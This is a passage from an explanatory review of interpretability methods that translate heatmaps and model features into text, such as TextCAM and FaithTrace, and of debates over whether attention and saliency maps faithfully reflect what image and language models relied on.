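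Among the 300 features for which these methods differed most in how well their descriptions located the feature, the blank-image method often correctly described a background where the description based on example images named an animal. Gemma 3 named an animal in 125 such cases with overlays but only 23 with masks, and InternVL3 did so in 125 and 19. One feature seemed to stand for thin, tangled branches, but the description based on example images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms".

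Overlays did better on another test, in which an image generator drew pictures from each description. The researchers estimated how often such a picture activated the feature more strongly than a random photo did. For Gemma 3, the figure was 79% with overlays and 72% with masks, while for InternVL3 the formats were almost level. The extra context may be the reason, since a picture of a bird on a branch can activate a branch feature even though the description names the wrong thing.

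These were features summarised over five images, whereas a translation usually covers one map for one answer. Neither comparison includes the strongest models of 2026, which may be better at reading overlays, though no verbaliser can recover pixels that a mask has blacked out.

### What a mask removes, and what its outline adds

The bird example shows why someone might want to remove context, but some regions are hard to recognise without it. A patch of melted cheese on black could belong to a pizza, a lasagne or a toasted sandwich, and a verbaliser that also receives the answer "pizza" will probably use that answer to identify the food. The mask then makes the text depend more on the language prior, although it was meant to make the text depend more on the map.

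Masks can also add information, because the outline of the visible region may suggest an object. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If a mask covers every pixel of the object, the mask's position alone still reveals the answer.

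Researchers made black-and-white masks from attribution maps for photos in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and trained a network to name each photo's class from its mask alone. With the most revealing maps, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

This network had learned from many masks, so a pretrained verbaliser might not do nearly as well. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) tests a slightly closer case. When the researchers covered sunglasses or obelisks in black or grey, which left the object's outline visible, a classifier's accuracy fell much less than it did with a masking method designed to depend less on the mask's shape. Maps for translation usually have coarser edges, but a pizza would still leave a rough disc on ALBEF's grid of 24 × 24 patches.

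If a verbaliser writes "a round pizza" about a masked image, the roundness may come from the photo or from the edge of the mask. Showing the verbaliser the same outline filled with plain white would be an easy check, but Nguyen, Pham and colleagues don't report such a test.

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise, which makes the edge much harder to detect. They developed this for testing attribution methods, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses it for that purpose. But in a translation prompt, the verbaliser might describe the blurred filling as if it were part of the scene.

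### Captions of the marked patches

A text-only verbaliser can't take an image as input, so another model has to describe the marked regions first. In *Plug-and-Play VQA*, Tiong, Li and colleagues (2022) do this with BLIP, a network for images and text. They wanted to answer questions about photos, but their method of turning a map into text could also help explain another model's answers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), a review, describes several methods that also use maps as parts of a larger system.

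BLIP first calculates a score for how well the photo matches the question. Tiong and colleagues then score each patch by weighting one layer's attention with gradients, much like the rule from Chefer and colleagues. But these are gradients of the match score, so the map isn't specific to any answer.

BLIP next samples 20 patches at random, weighted toward the more relevant ones, and writes a caption from those patches alone. It repeats this until it has 100 captions. UnifiedQAv2, a language model trained only on text, then receives the question and the captions and produces the answer.

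For one photo, the question was whether there was an audience in the background. The language model answered "no" when it was given captions of the whole image, which were about kites. It correctly answered "yes" when the captions were guided by the map, because these mentioned a crowd of people.

On the VQAv2 questions, the language model scored 33.4% without captions. It scored 58.6% with 100 captions of the whole image, 58.4% with captions of randomly chosen patches, and 62.1% with captions guided by the map. The map helps, but most of the improvement comes from having captions at all.

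This preserves the map's grading better than one might expect. Strongly marked patches come up more often, so what they show tends to appear in more of the captions. But the captions lose the patches' positions and don't indicate which words came from which patch. The captioning model also has its own language prior and makes mistakes, such as repeating the word "plaid" five times in a row in one caption.

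### A template filled in by a program

Tursun, Denman and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models*, keep the positions by having a program fill in a fixed template. Their maps come from a version of Grad-CAM applied to the classifier ResNet50. The program works through these steps:

1. It applies a threshold to the map, so that only high-scoring areas remain.
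2. It treats each connected area as one object and draws a rectangle around it.
3. It cuts this rectangle out of the photo, and CLIP picks the best label from the categories of the COCO dataset.
4. It divides the photo into nine equal cells, such as "top-left" and "centre", and notes which one contains the middle of the rectangle. It also calculates how much of the photo the rectangle covers.
5. It divides the rectangle into nine cells as well and picks the three with the highest average scores.
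6. It takes the pixels in the rectangle that score above 0.5, gives each one of 93 colour names and keeps the three most common.

For a photo of a go-kart, the caption described one object in the centre, a "car", that covered 68.44% of the image and was mainly pale yellow, pale orange and black. The map covered both the go-kart and its driver, but they formed one connected area, so the caption could include only one label. In another photo, the program called one of two identical objects a "kite" and the other a "bird".

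Tursun and colleagues blame such errors on how the program locates objects and on CLIP's labelling, and expect better components to reduce them. They corrected both captions before passing them to ChatGPT, so their examples don't show how a language model would have handled the mistakes. Better components also wouldn't fix the gaps in COCO's categories. COCO has no category for go-karts, so even a perfect classifier would have given the go-kart another label. It has a category for pizza but none for cheese or crust, so the template could produce "It is a pizza" for the pizza photo, which doesn't explain why the task model answered "yes".

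People can check text in this format line by line. If the caption places an object in the top-left cell, anyone with the map can verify the position and trace a wrong label to CLIP. With an overlay, the same vision-language model finds the region, names it and writes the sentence, so it is much harder to tell where an error came from.

### A table of contributions

Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, go furthest in replacing the picture. Their task model, FaceNet, compares two photos of faces and produces a similarity score. The researchers divide the face into named regions, such as "right eye" and "left cheek". They remove one region from both photos and calculate the score again:

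*Δs = original similarity − similarity without the region*

A positive value means the region increased the faces' similarity according to the task model, and a negative value means the region reduced it. The researchers then weight the values by how important each region is across many photos, so the numbers in the table don't describe this pair of photos alone. With 30 regions, the most important gets a weight of 30 and the least important a weight of 1.

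The ten regions with the largest values go into a table, and a language model receives it with the similarity score and an explanation of the signs. It gets no photos. Doh and colleagues tried three small models with about 7 billion parameters each. Here is what they wrote about five of the regions in one example:

| Region | Value | CodeLlama-7B | Zephyr-7B | Beagle14-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right eye | −0.0039 | Both different and similar | Different | Not mentioned |
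| Central forehead | −0.0002 | Both different and similar | Similar (wrong) | Similar (wrong) |
| Right cheek | −0.0001 | Both different and similar | Different | Similar (wrong) |
| Left cheek | +0.0001 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Similar |
| Left side of the nose | +0.0003 | Different (wrong) | Similar | Different (wrong) |

Beagle14-7B even wrote that it had no numerical values for the regions, but its text was the most popular of the three in a survey of 61 people. It was preferred by 43% of participants with a technical background and 44% of the others. Participants liked its clear structure and its references to the map's colours.

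The prompt calls every value of zero or more "similar" and every negative value "dissimilar", with no range in between for regions that hardly matter. A verbaliser that follows it perfectly must report that the left cheeks look alike and the right cheeks don't, even if their values are only 0.0001 and -0.0001.

Current models would probably copy ten signs correctly, but they couldn't describe what the regions look like because the table doesn't contain that information. In one of the paper's examples, two photos show the same person, with eyes open in one and closed in the other, and the map correctly marks the eyes as different. A table for this pair would give the eyes negative values, but it wouldn't show that they were closed in one photo.

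## Can the words say what the model used, and not only where it looked?

An overlay, a masked image and a table of contributions all leave out which features of a region the task model used. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a map that highlights a bird's beak. A verbaliser has to guess whether the beak's shape, colour or texture mattered, and it will probably pick whatever people usually mention about that bird.

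The network's channels hold information about what the model used. The image classifier ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer, and each is a small grid of activations that are high wherever a certain pattern occurs in the photo. Grad-CAM and related methods add these grids together into one map, so the map no longer shows which channel made a spot bright. TextCAM therefore works with the channels and doesn't use the map image.

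### From channels to phrases

The map for a class is a weighted sum:

*V = Σⱼ wⱼ · Aⱼ*

Here *Aⱼ* is the grid of channel *j* and *wⱼ* is the channel's weight for the class. In the simplest version, called class activation mapping, the weights come straight from the classifier's last layer, while Grad-CAM calculates them from gradients. TextCAM keeps the weights but replaces each grid with a direction in CLIP's embedding space that represents what the channel responds to. It finds the directions as follows:

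1. It runs a pool of reference images through the task model and averages each channel's grid, which gives one number per channel and image.
2. For each channel, it takes the 100 images with the highest numbers and the 100 with the lowest.
3. CLIP's image encoder turns these 200 images into embeddings.
4. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction *pⱼ* that best separates the two groups.

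"Best" means that *pⱼ* maximises this ratio, with everything measured along the direction:

*(distance between the two groups' averages)² / spread within the groups*

If a channel responds to red things, *pⱼ* should point from "not red" towards "red". CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so a program can compare this direction with phrase embeddings.

For a new photo, TextCAM adds up the directions:

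*T = Σⱼ wⱼ · aⱼ · pⱼ*

where *aⱼ* is the average activation of channel *j* in this photo. With the weights from ResNet-50's last layer, the products *wⱼ · aⱼ* add up to the score for the class, apart from a constant. A channel therefore counts as much towards the text as it did towards the score.

The last step approximates *T* with a mix of a few phrases from a fixed vocabulary. If *eᵢ* is the embedding of phrase *i* and *ωᵢ* is its amount, which can't be negative, the program minimises

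*½ ‖T − Σᵢ ωᵢ eᵢ‖² + α Σᵢ ωᵢ + β Σᵢ≠ₖ ωᵢ ωₖ (eᵢ · eₖ)*

The first term keeps the mix close to *T*. The term with *α* keeps the number of phrases small, and the term with *β* discourages near-synonyms such as "crimson" and "scarlet". By default, the output is the five phrases with the largest amounts.

TextCAM can also assign each channel to one of these phrases and draw a separate map for each phrase. For a photo of an egret, the maps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" each highlighted a different region.

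No language model writes a sentence here. GPT-4o helped draw up the general vocabulary, but it never received the photo or the classifier's answer, so the words are much less likely to come from the kind of language prior that lets OPT finish a sentence about any train station.

### Two classifiers with the same heatmap

To test whether the phrases name the right property, Zhao and colleagues needed a model that relied on a known property. They rendered 400 scenes in the style of CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn objects, with 100 each of red cubes, blue cubes, red balls and blue balls. They then added two linear classifiers, one for shape and one for colour, to the same frozen network. Colour doesn't predict shape in these scenes, so using it wouldn't help the shape classifier.

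For a blue cube, Grad-CAM produced nearly identical maps for the shape classifier and the colour classifier, since both maps covered the cube. TextCAM returned "cube" for the shape classifier and "blue" for the colour classifier. A vision-language model describing the overlays would have received almost the same image for both classifiers.

A simplified case with two channels and invented numbers shows how this is possible. Both classifiers use the same network, so the activations and the directions are the same for both, and only the weights differ:

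| Channel responds to | Activation *a* | Shape classifier: *w* | Shape classifier: *w · a* | Colour classifier: *w* | Colour classifier: *w · a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Blue things | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 1.35 |

Both channels are active over the whole cube, so either set of weights produces a map that is bright over the cube. But the sum *T* points mostly towards "cube" with one set and mostly towards "blue" with the other.

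TextCAM's top word was correct for all 100 new images per classifier, including scenes with yellow cylinders added as a distraction. But the test was easy in two ways.

The vocabulary had only six words (red, blue, yellow, cube, ball and cylinder), and the correct word was always the class name. A program that repeated the classifier's answer would also have scored 100%. The result still has some value, because TextCAM doesn't receive the answer as a word and has to recover it from the weights. But the test doesn't show that TextCAM could find a feature the class name leaves out, such as a cardboard box that led the classifier to answer "pizza".

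The reference images were also CLEVR scenes, but without the yellow cylinders. Unlike ordinary photos, which differ in many ways, these scenes differed in little besides colour, shape and layout, so the directions could hardly have pointed to anything else.

### Less tidy evidence

The paper's other experiments are harder to interpret. In one, a shape classifier learned from scenes in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls red and 90% of the cylinders yellow. Zhao and colleagues then set to zero the 175 of the network's 2,048 channels that carried the most information about colour. On scenes with balanced colours, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.3%.

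They present this as debiasing guided by TextCAM, but they chose the channels with a separate classifier trained on colour labels, not with the phrases. The more relevant result is that the phrases shifted from colour to shape after those channels were set to zero. A channel set to zero adds nothing to *T*, so the shift suggests that the directions of these channels had pointed towards colour words. However, the paper gives no figures for the shift.

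Accuracy also rose on scenes with the original bias, from 87.7% to 95.3%, even though colour still predicted shape well there. Removing a shortcut may therefore not fully explain the gain.

Another experiment used DomainNet, a dataset with images of the same kinds of objects in different styles. The researchers trained separate ResNet-50 networks on photos, clip art, sketches and quick drawings, and used TextCAM to select from 590 words for colour, shape and texture. Shape words dominated for the sketches and quick drawings, while colour words were relatively more common for clip art.

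This fits what one would expect the networks to use. However, if each network's reference images came from the style it was trained on, black-and-white drawings would lead to few colour words for almost any network. Running TextCAM on an untrained network would show how much of the pattern comes from the images alone.

The paper shows only examples, with no scores, for ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes) and for a dataset of 200 bird species. There is therefore no score for the beak problem that motivates the method.

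### Whose associations are they?

TextCAM's weights and activations come from the task model, but its words come from CLIP. Suppose a channel responds to round outlines, and most of the round things in the reference photos are pizzas. The channel's top 100 images will contain a lot of cheese, and the direction that separates them in CLIP's space may lie closer to "cheese" than to "round". TextCAM would then report "cheese" even though the network had used the outline. The CLEVR scenes ruled out this mix-up because every colour appeared equally often with every shape.

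A clean separation of the two groups doesn't prove much either. The paper's version of CLIP produces 512-dimensional embeddings, and with that many dimensions, some direction will almost always separate two sets of 100 points, even random ones. A better check would be whether a channel's direction also predicts its activation on images that weren't used to find the direction. Zhao and colleagues test the final phrases but not the individual directions.

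The fixed vocabulary causes a different kind of error. If it includes "brown" but not "cardboard", TextCAM will describe the evidence of a network that relied on cardboard as "brown" or something less accurate. TextCAM also can't give a phrase a negative weight, so it can't report that something was absent, even though a network may favour "pizza" partly because it finds no upper bun.

In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) object more generally that similarity in CLIP's space is only a correlation. ZS-A2T's matching step has the same weakness. Covering part of the photo wouldn't show which phrase affected the answer, because "snake body" and "scaly texture" would both mean covering nearly the same pixels.

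Their method, FaithTrace, checks phrases inside the classifier. It first fits a linear map from the classifier's features to CLIP's space, and uses it to find the small change in the features that would bring them closer to a phrase such as "orange plumage". It then calculates how this change would affect the class score:

*influence = gradient of the class score · direction towards the phrase*

A negative influence means that moving towards the phrase makes the predicted class less likely. The researchers measured this for 1,000 ImageNet photos, with candidate phrases from GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These are the shares of top phrases that had a negative influence:

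| How the phrase was chosen | ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-S/8 (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the candidates | 85.5% | 78.7% |
| Text-To-Concept (2023), by similarity to the whole photo's features | 39.0% | 48.7% |
| TEXTER (2025), by similarity to the most influential features | 25.4% | 62.5% |
| FaithTrace | 3.6% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace scores best by design, since it ranks phrases by the same quantity the comparison measures. The figures for the other methods are more informative and rather discouraging, although the comparison didn't include TextCAM. The top row is odd because the language models wrote these phrases to fit the predicted class, but most of them lowered that class's score. Perhaps the classifiers don't use most of what people would mention, or perhaps the linear map often maps a phrase to the wrong direction.

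High influence also doesn't show that the feature mattered in a particular photo. In a network with a linear last layer, such as ResNet-50, the gradient of the class score is the same for every photo, so the photo affects the result only through the phrase's direction and the list of candidates.

When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", and most training photos of these herons show wetlands. The wetland background could well explain the mistake, but the phrase might also describe the heron class in general and have little to do with this photo. TextCAM ties its text more closely to the photo, because a channel that is inactive in the photo contributes nothing to the text.

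### Other routes from features to words

The same three researchers describe TEXTER in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025). The program finds the six internal features that contributed most to the answer and generates an artificial image that activates them strongly. It then picks the phrases that best fit this image, again through a linear map to CLIP. For a photo that a classifier labelled "cat", Text-To-Concept returned "cushions" and TEXTER returned "whisker spots". "Whisker spots" is a better reason for "cat", but, as the table shows, TEXTER's phrases often failed the later test, especially with the transformer.

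*Language Model as Visual Explainer* (Yang and Wang, 2024) explains images without CLIP. A language model such as GPT-4 writes a tree of attributes for each class, such as "wet nose" for a dog, and a search engine or image generator supplies 5 to 30 pictures of each attribute. The model being explained processes these pictures, and the program explains a new photo by the attributes whose pictures have features most similar to the photo's.

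All the comparisons therefore happen in the task model's own feature space. But a picture of a wet nose usually shows the rest of the dog too, so a match could come from the fur. The matching also doesn't use the classifier's weights, so it shows which attributes the network represents similarly, but not which ones counted towards the answer.

In *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) aim for full sentences. They train a small network to turn a class name into the classifier's weights for that class. Training takes about 10 seconds, and the network can then map any other text into the classifier's feature space. To explain a photo, their program steers a language model much as ZeroCap does, but it adjusts a few extra vectors and uses the classifier's features instead of CLIP's.

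In one example, a classifier mistook a photo of a turtle for a volcano. The heatmaps covered the turtle but did not show why the classifier was wrong. The sentence included a bright red glow, which suggests that the photo's colour caused the mistake. It also included fire and lava flows, which a language model would write about any volcano.

The small network learns from only 1,000 class names, which limits how well it handles new ones. When the researchers left out 100 names, ResNet-50 correctly classified 33% of the photos from those classes using the predicted weights, compared with 67% for the classes in training. A phrase like "a bright red glow" is even less like a class name, so its position in the feature space is probably even less reliable. Sammani and Deligiannis argue that aligning a text encoder with a classifier's features, as CLIP's training does, isn't faithful to the classifier,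 but they use CLIP to choose the final sentence from several attempts.

Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, doubt that this training would work with far fewer classes. Their own system, for chest X-rays, learns from clinicians' explanations (as few as five per diagnosis), so it isn't zero-shot. In training, it generates an X-ray from each explanation and compares the task model's features for this image with those for the original.

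Although the other methods are zero-shot, most of them still fit something:

| Method | What it fits or trains | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|
| TextCAM (Zhao and colleagues) | One direction per channel, from 200 images each | Fixed vocabulary |
| TEXTER (Yamauchi and colleagues) | A linear map to CLIP, and a network that separates features | 130 candidate phrases per prediction |
| FaithTrace (Yamauchi and colleagues) | A linear map to CLIP | 130 candidate phrases per prediction |
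| Language Model as Visual Explainer (Yang and Wang) | Nothing for the explanation | Attribute trees from a language model |
| Zero-shot explanations (Sammani and Deligiannis) | A small network from class names to weights, and extra vectors for each photo | Free text from a language model |

All five methods explain image classifiers, and none can directly use the attention map of a visual question answering model. TextCAM needs a separate weight for each channel, but an attention head multiplies everything it takes from a patch by the same number. The weight on a patch of pizza, for example, applies equally to its colour, texture and shape. Grad-CAM can supply separate weights for a transformer's channels, but Zhao and colleagues found these weights less stable in some transformers, and their evidence there consists of examples.

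## Does the map show what the model relied on?

A verbaliser can describe a map perfectly and still be wrong about what the model relied on, as when the map marked the cheese but the answer depended on the lid of the pizza box. A stronger language model would only describe the cheese in more detail, because the map is its only information about the model.

Researchers have argued since 2019 about how often attention maps are wrong in this way. The argument began with text models, where the map is a set of weights over words.

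### Two heatmaps for one film review

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions and were common before transformers. In these models, a single attention layer gives each word a weight, and the output depends on the weighted average of the words' internal representations.

One of these networks read a review that called a film "a waste of time", and scored it 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The attention map highlighted "waste", which looks like a sensible reason. Jain and Wallace then left the rest of the network as it was and searched for different weights *α′* that would

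maximise *distance(α′, α)* while *|output(α′) − output(α)| ≤ 0.01*

where *α* stands for the original weights. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. Simply shuffling the original weights among the words changed the score by a median of 0.006. In most of their datasets, the search found very different weights for a large share of the texts.

Jain and Wallace also compared the weights with gradients, using a rank correlation that is 1 for full agreement and 0 for none. In a BiLSTM, the correlation was 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, both figures rose to about 0.65. They suspect the correlation is lower in the BiLSTM because it mixes information between words before the attention step, so a weight on "waste" may apply to information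 from neighbouring words.

In some cases, moving the attention did change the output. This happened, for example, when a network classified a patient as diabetic from hospital notes, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also caution that gradients aren't a ground truth, and that a prediction may have several good explanations.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the search because it produced new weights separately for each text, and no trained network had computed them. An average film review in this dataset has 179 tokens, and the network reduces them to one score, so we should expect many sets of weights to lead to the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, but not necessarily the only one.

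"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four stricter tests of whether attention explains a network's output. One test gave every word the same attention weight. A network that sorted news articles by topic barely changed, with its F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) going from 0.964 to 0.960, but the score of a network that identified diabetes from hospital records fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If a network performs about as well without learned attention weights, changing those weights can't show much about whether attention explains its output.

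In another test, they trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a lot between these runs anyway, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found for these patients less impressive.

They then trained a second network to match the first one's outputs while attending to different words. This is a fairer test than the original search because one set of trained parameters has to work for every text. On film reviews, the second network was as accurate as the first, and its attention differed by an average of 0.41, out of a maximum of about 0.69. So a network can match another's outputs while attending to different words, but its attention can change much less than the original search suggested.

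The last test used attention weights as a guide for a simpler network that processes each word without its context. These are the F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
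| From the second, adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler network, and the adversarial ones did worse except on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention learns something meaningful about how words relate to the answer. That seems right, but it doesn't quite show that the weights reflect what the BiLSTM relied on. A person who underlined "waste" in the review would also help the simpler network, without knowing anything about the BiLSTM.

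The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should make people hesitate to treat attention as the one true explanation of a prediction.

### What carries over to rollout

Neither paper tested a vision-language model. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute is mostly about text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, while a transformer has many. Attention rollout, which traces information back through the layers, was designed to address the mixing problem that Jain and Wallace suspected.

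Attention clearly matters in vision-language models. In ALBEF, the task model of ZS-A2T, cross-attention is the only route from the photo to the question tokens, and *Do MLLMs Really See It* found that weakening attention to relevant regions lowered accuracy in more recent models. But this doesn't show that the exact weights on a map matter. An easy way to test that would be to run ALBEF with equal weights on all patches, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with words.

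Rollout also leaves out what the weights multiply. What a patch adds to the mix is its weight times a vector calculated from its content:

*contribution = w · v*

Suppose a patch of tablecloth has an attention weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 0.1, while a patch of cheese has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2. Multiplying weight by length, the tablecloth contributes 0.05 and the cheese contributes 0.2. Rollout uses only the weights, so it would score the tablecloth five times as high as the cheese, although the cheese contributes four times as much.

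Gradients help show what the model relied on. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words from texts in order of importance and recorded how soon the classifier's decision flipped. Attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the important words better than attention alone. In *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, Dong and Crisan (2025) also multiply attention by its gradient for models that answer questions about charts, because attention alone doesn't reveal how much each part of the input influenced the answer.

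Their maps differ for every layer and every token of the question, and they found that no single image always captures the whole process. A translator must therefore first choose or average the maps, and two reasonable choices could lead to different sentences about the same answer.

Even an accurate record of attention may not explain a model's answer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a language model not to say a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the mention of the forbidden word received 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it didn't, while "Do not" received 0.6% either way. The paper calls attention a routing signal, which shows where information could flow but not whether the model used it. This matches the BLIP-2 example, where the model attended to the right text but still misread "moma".

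Another remaining concern is that the same answer can come with two different maps. *The elephant in the interpretability room* describes a way to train text models to put little attention on words that their predictions demonstrably depend on. For image models, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) found in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* that an attacker can change the explanation heatmaps of CLIP models without changing the prediction.

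### Maps of a scrambled network

Some attribution maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and recalculated the map at each stage. A map that stays the same while the network loses everything it learned can't explain what the network learned.

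For a photo of a junco, a small bird, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the researchers randomised the layers of Inception v3, an image classifier. The maps from Guided Backprop, a gradient method that drops negative values as it works back through the network, stayed nearly the same even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained network. A verbaliser could therefore write "The model focused on the bird's beak and wings" from such a map even if the network had never learned about birds.

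With Integrated Gradients, the bird remained visible, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the class, soon bore no relation to the original ones. The format of the prompt would matter, because an overlay that ignores the signs would still show a bird, while a table of signed values would reveal the change.

In a second check, the researchers shuffled the training labels so that a network could only memorise them. The network learned the labels of more than 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, which made the network's answer look well founded.

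Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail these checks because of the choice of images. If a photo contains one centred object, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object, so similar maps don't necessarily mean the method is at fault.

Yona and Greenfeld put two photos side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes, here the espresso. The trained network's maps covered the espresso, while an untrained network's maps covered both objects. This was true of plain gradients and of Guided Backprop, so both methods passed the check. But Yona and Greenfeld worry that the check is too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

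*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that pure noise easily passes these checks. A map of random dots looks completely different each time it is generated, so it appears to be very sensitive to the network's weights. Gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an advantage in these checks.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map shouldn't change completely when researchers scramble the network's upper layers. If the lower layers barely respond to a lake's surface, the lake will remain unimportant whatever the upper layers do. When the team instead replaced parts of photos with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the class score, Guided Backprop did clearly better than plain gradients.

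Here is how four methods did:

| Method | Scrambled weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | Two objects, one relevant (Yona and Greenfeld) | Blurring regions (Binder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passes | Passes | Worse than Guided Backprop |
| Guided Backprop | Fails | Passes | Better than the gradient methods |
| Integrated Gradients | Passes only if the map keeps its signs | Not tested | Worse than Guided Backprop |
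| Grad-CAM | Passes | Not tested | Not tested |

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that scrambling a network's weights changes the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same check to a vision transformer designed to produce a score for each patch, and the maps changed considerably. But passing the check rules out only one way for a map to be wrong, since a map could react strongly to the weights and still highlight the cheese when the model relied on the lid.

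The rollout in ZS-A2T would fail the first stage of the check by design. That stage would scramble ALBEF's decoder, which the map leaves out, so the map would stay the same even if ALBEF's answer changed. If ALBEF then answered "Is this a pizza?" with "skateboard", OPT would have to explain that answer with help from the same masked image of cheese.

### Bright patches with little of the image in them

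Some bright spots appear because transformers use certain tokens for purposes largely unrelated to the image patches they represent. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found such tokens in the DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III families of image models. In a large DINOv2 model, about 2% of the patches had embeddings roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches were usually in plain background areas, where they looked like their neighbours, and they appeared as isolated peaks in the attention maps.

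To find out what these tokens contain, the researchers trained simple classifiers on single tokens from the model's output. Here are some of the results:

| What the classifier had to predict from one token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The class of a food photo | 74.2% | 93.5% |
| The class of an aircraft photo | 17.1% | 79.1% |

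The high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch but contained a lot about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues think the model learns to recognise patches it doesn't need and reuses their tokens to store this global information.

Suppose one of these tokens lies over a plain bit of tablecloth in the pizza photo. ZS-A2T's mask might leave only that white cloth visible, and the verbaliser might write "It is on a table", which sounds like a fair reason to think something is a pizza. A vision-language model given the map as an overlay could write that the task model relied on the tablecloth instead of the food. Both texts would describe the map correctly, but the token over the cloth may have held information about the cheese and the crust. In that case, the second text would lead someone to look for a bias that doesn't exist.

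Rollout only partly corrects for this. It gives some credit to the patches the token collected information from, but it assumes that the token keeps its original content, which the position test contradicts. Darcet and colleagues didn't test ALBEF, but its 12-layer image encoder is about the size of the smaller OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models that had the problem, so ALBEF would be worth checking.

Some image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 draw high attention whatever the text is about, which creates bright spots on the map. *See What You Are Told* calls these tokens visual attention sinks. They have extreme values in the same few dimensions as the token that marks the start of a text, which also draws a lot of attention but carries little meaning. When the researchers removed the sinks, the model performed about as well as before.

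These seem to be different tokens from those Darcet and colleagues found. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely ignores the image encoder's high-norm tokens and develops its own sinks. The tokens that become sinks are already more than 95% similar across images before the language model's first layer. A sink over the tablecloth would therefore be almost the same as one in a photo of a bus. "It is on a table" would be wrong here too, this time because the bright token carries almost nothing about the photo.

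There are several ways to clean up the maps. Darcet and colleagues added a few spare tokens, called registers, to the input and trained the models again, after which the peaks disappeared. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar effect without retraining by editing the neurons that create the high-norm tokens. For sinks in a language model, a program can calculate

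*max |x[d]| / √(average of all x[k]²)*

over the few dimensions *d* that are typical of sinks, where *x* is the token's internal representation, and drop any token with a value of at least 20.

Zhang and colleagues divide the question's map by the map for a general description. This should also help, because a sink is bright in both. Suppose the tablecloth scores 0.09 in each map, while the cheese scores 0.03 for the pizza question and 0.01 for the general description. The tablecloth's ratio is then 1 and the cheese's is 3, so the cheese becomes the brighter of the two.

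Cleaning the map can't recover evidence that it never showed, though. If a high-norm token over the tablecloth carried the information about the cheese, deleting that bright spot would stop the verbaliser from mentioning the tablecloth, but the map might still be dark over the cheese.

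## How much of the text comes from the map, and how much from the language model?

A verbaliser can often produce a good sentence from its language prior alone, so a sentence can match the map without depending on it. If the prompt asks why something is a pizza, the output may well mention melted cheese whether the map marks the cheese, the lid of the delivery box or nothing at all.

### Reasons without a photo

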